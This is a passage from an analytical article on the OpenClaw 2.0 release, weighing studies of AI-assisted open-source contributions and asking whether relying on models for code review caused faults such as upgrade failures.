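The same thing could easily happen at OpenClaw, which is also a harness. The study found the most trouble after changes to the connection with the model and to how the harness manages long conversations, and OpenClaw changed both for 2.0. The replies that stopped before the agent gave an answer may be an example. But the study tested one harness with one model on programming tasks, and most OpenClaw users want help with messages and errands. OpenClaw's tests also include realistic conversations. The project could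 look for similar effects by testing every release on the same errands with the same model and publishing the success rate and token use.

### Research on AI-assisted contributions

In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no broad decline in signs of code quality or in the share of pull requests merged after open-source projects started using AI. They collected 13,360 conversations with AI coding assistants from 1,356 projects and linked them to each project's history. The main before-and-after comparison used 608 projects.

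These were mostly small projects. The 1,240 that remained after screening had 2,369 contributors in total, about two per project, and averaged fewer than eight pull requests each. The result is weak evidence about OpenClaw 2.0, because a person working almost alone usually knows what they asked the AI to do, while OpenClaw's maintainers merged work from hundreds of strangers.

Fang and colleagues' survey is closer to OpenClaw's situation. Developers expected other people's AI-generated code to be harder to maintain than their own. But only 25 of the 589 people who received the survey answered it, and they gave opinions rather than measurements of how much work maintenance took.

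Larger studies of code written by agents have found more mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, who found that projects sped up briefly after adopting the coding agent Cursor, while their code became more complex and produced more warnings for much longer. Popescu and colleagues linked agents' contributions to more rewriting after the merge. If OpenClaw followed this pattern, much of the work 2.0 created would come in the months after the release, and counting only the early repairs would understate it.

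Fang and colleagues also cite Nachuma and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged more pull requests from agents when reviewers had given specific, usable feedback, and fewer when the changes were large or disrupted other people's work. The feedback may not have caused the merges, since reviewers tend to spend more time on changes they already want. The finding applies only loosely to OpenClaw, because its maintainers often corrected the code themselves instead of commenting. But it supports the project's rules on keeping pull requests to one topic and discussing large changes first.

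### Did automated review work?

Supporters of OpenClaw's approach can argue that 2.0 shows a project can automate most code review. Models probably did most of the close reading of the code, and some users still upgraded without trouble. When faults appeared, the team fixed many of them within days. Koc wrote that the team had "waited till the experience on this was out of this world".

The main weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured what the automated reviewers missed. The worst known faults were in upgrades, which the team had taken extra time to test. Quick fixes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a fix comes too late for a user who has already lost a conversation or missed a scheduled job.

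The maintainers almost certainly merged many changes faster than they could understand them, since they had perhaps seven minutes for each pull request. This matters most when separate parts of the program affect each other, as when Doctor's lock stopped the Gateway. A person or model reviewing one pull request at a time can easily miss such a fault.

But people who review code slowly also miss faults, and moving data on so many different computers would have gone wrong for some users at any pace. So the evidence supports the critics' claim that people could have understood only a little of the code, but it doesn't show that a slower process would have produced a better release.

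OpenClaw could test this with its own records. It could take 100 faults it fixed after 2.0, trace each to the pull request that introduced it, and find out whether a person had read the code closely or had relied on a model's review. It could then compare those pull requests with others of similar size and risk that caused no known problems. If the faulty changes had received much less human attention, the project would know where its maintainers' time would help most.
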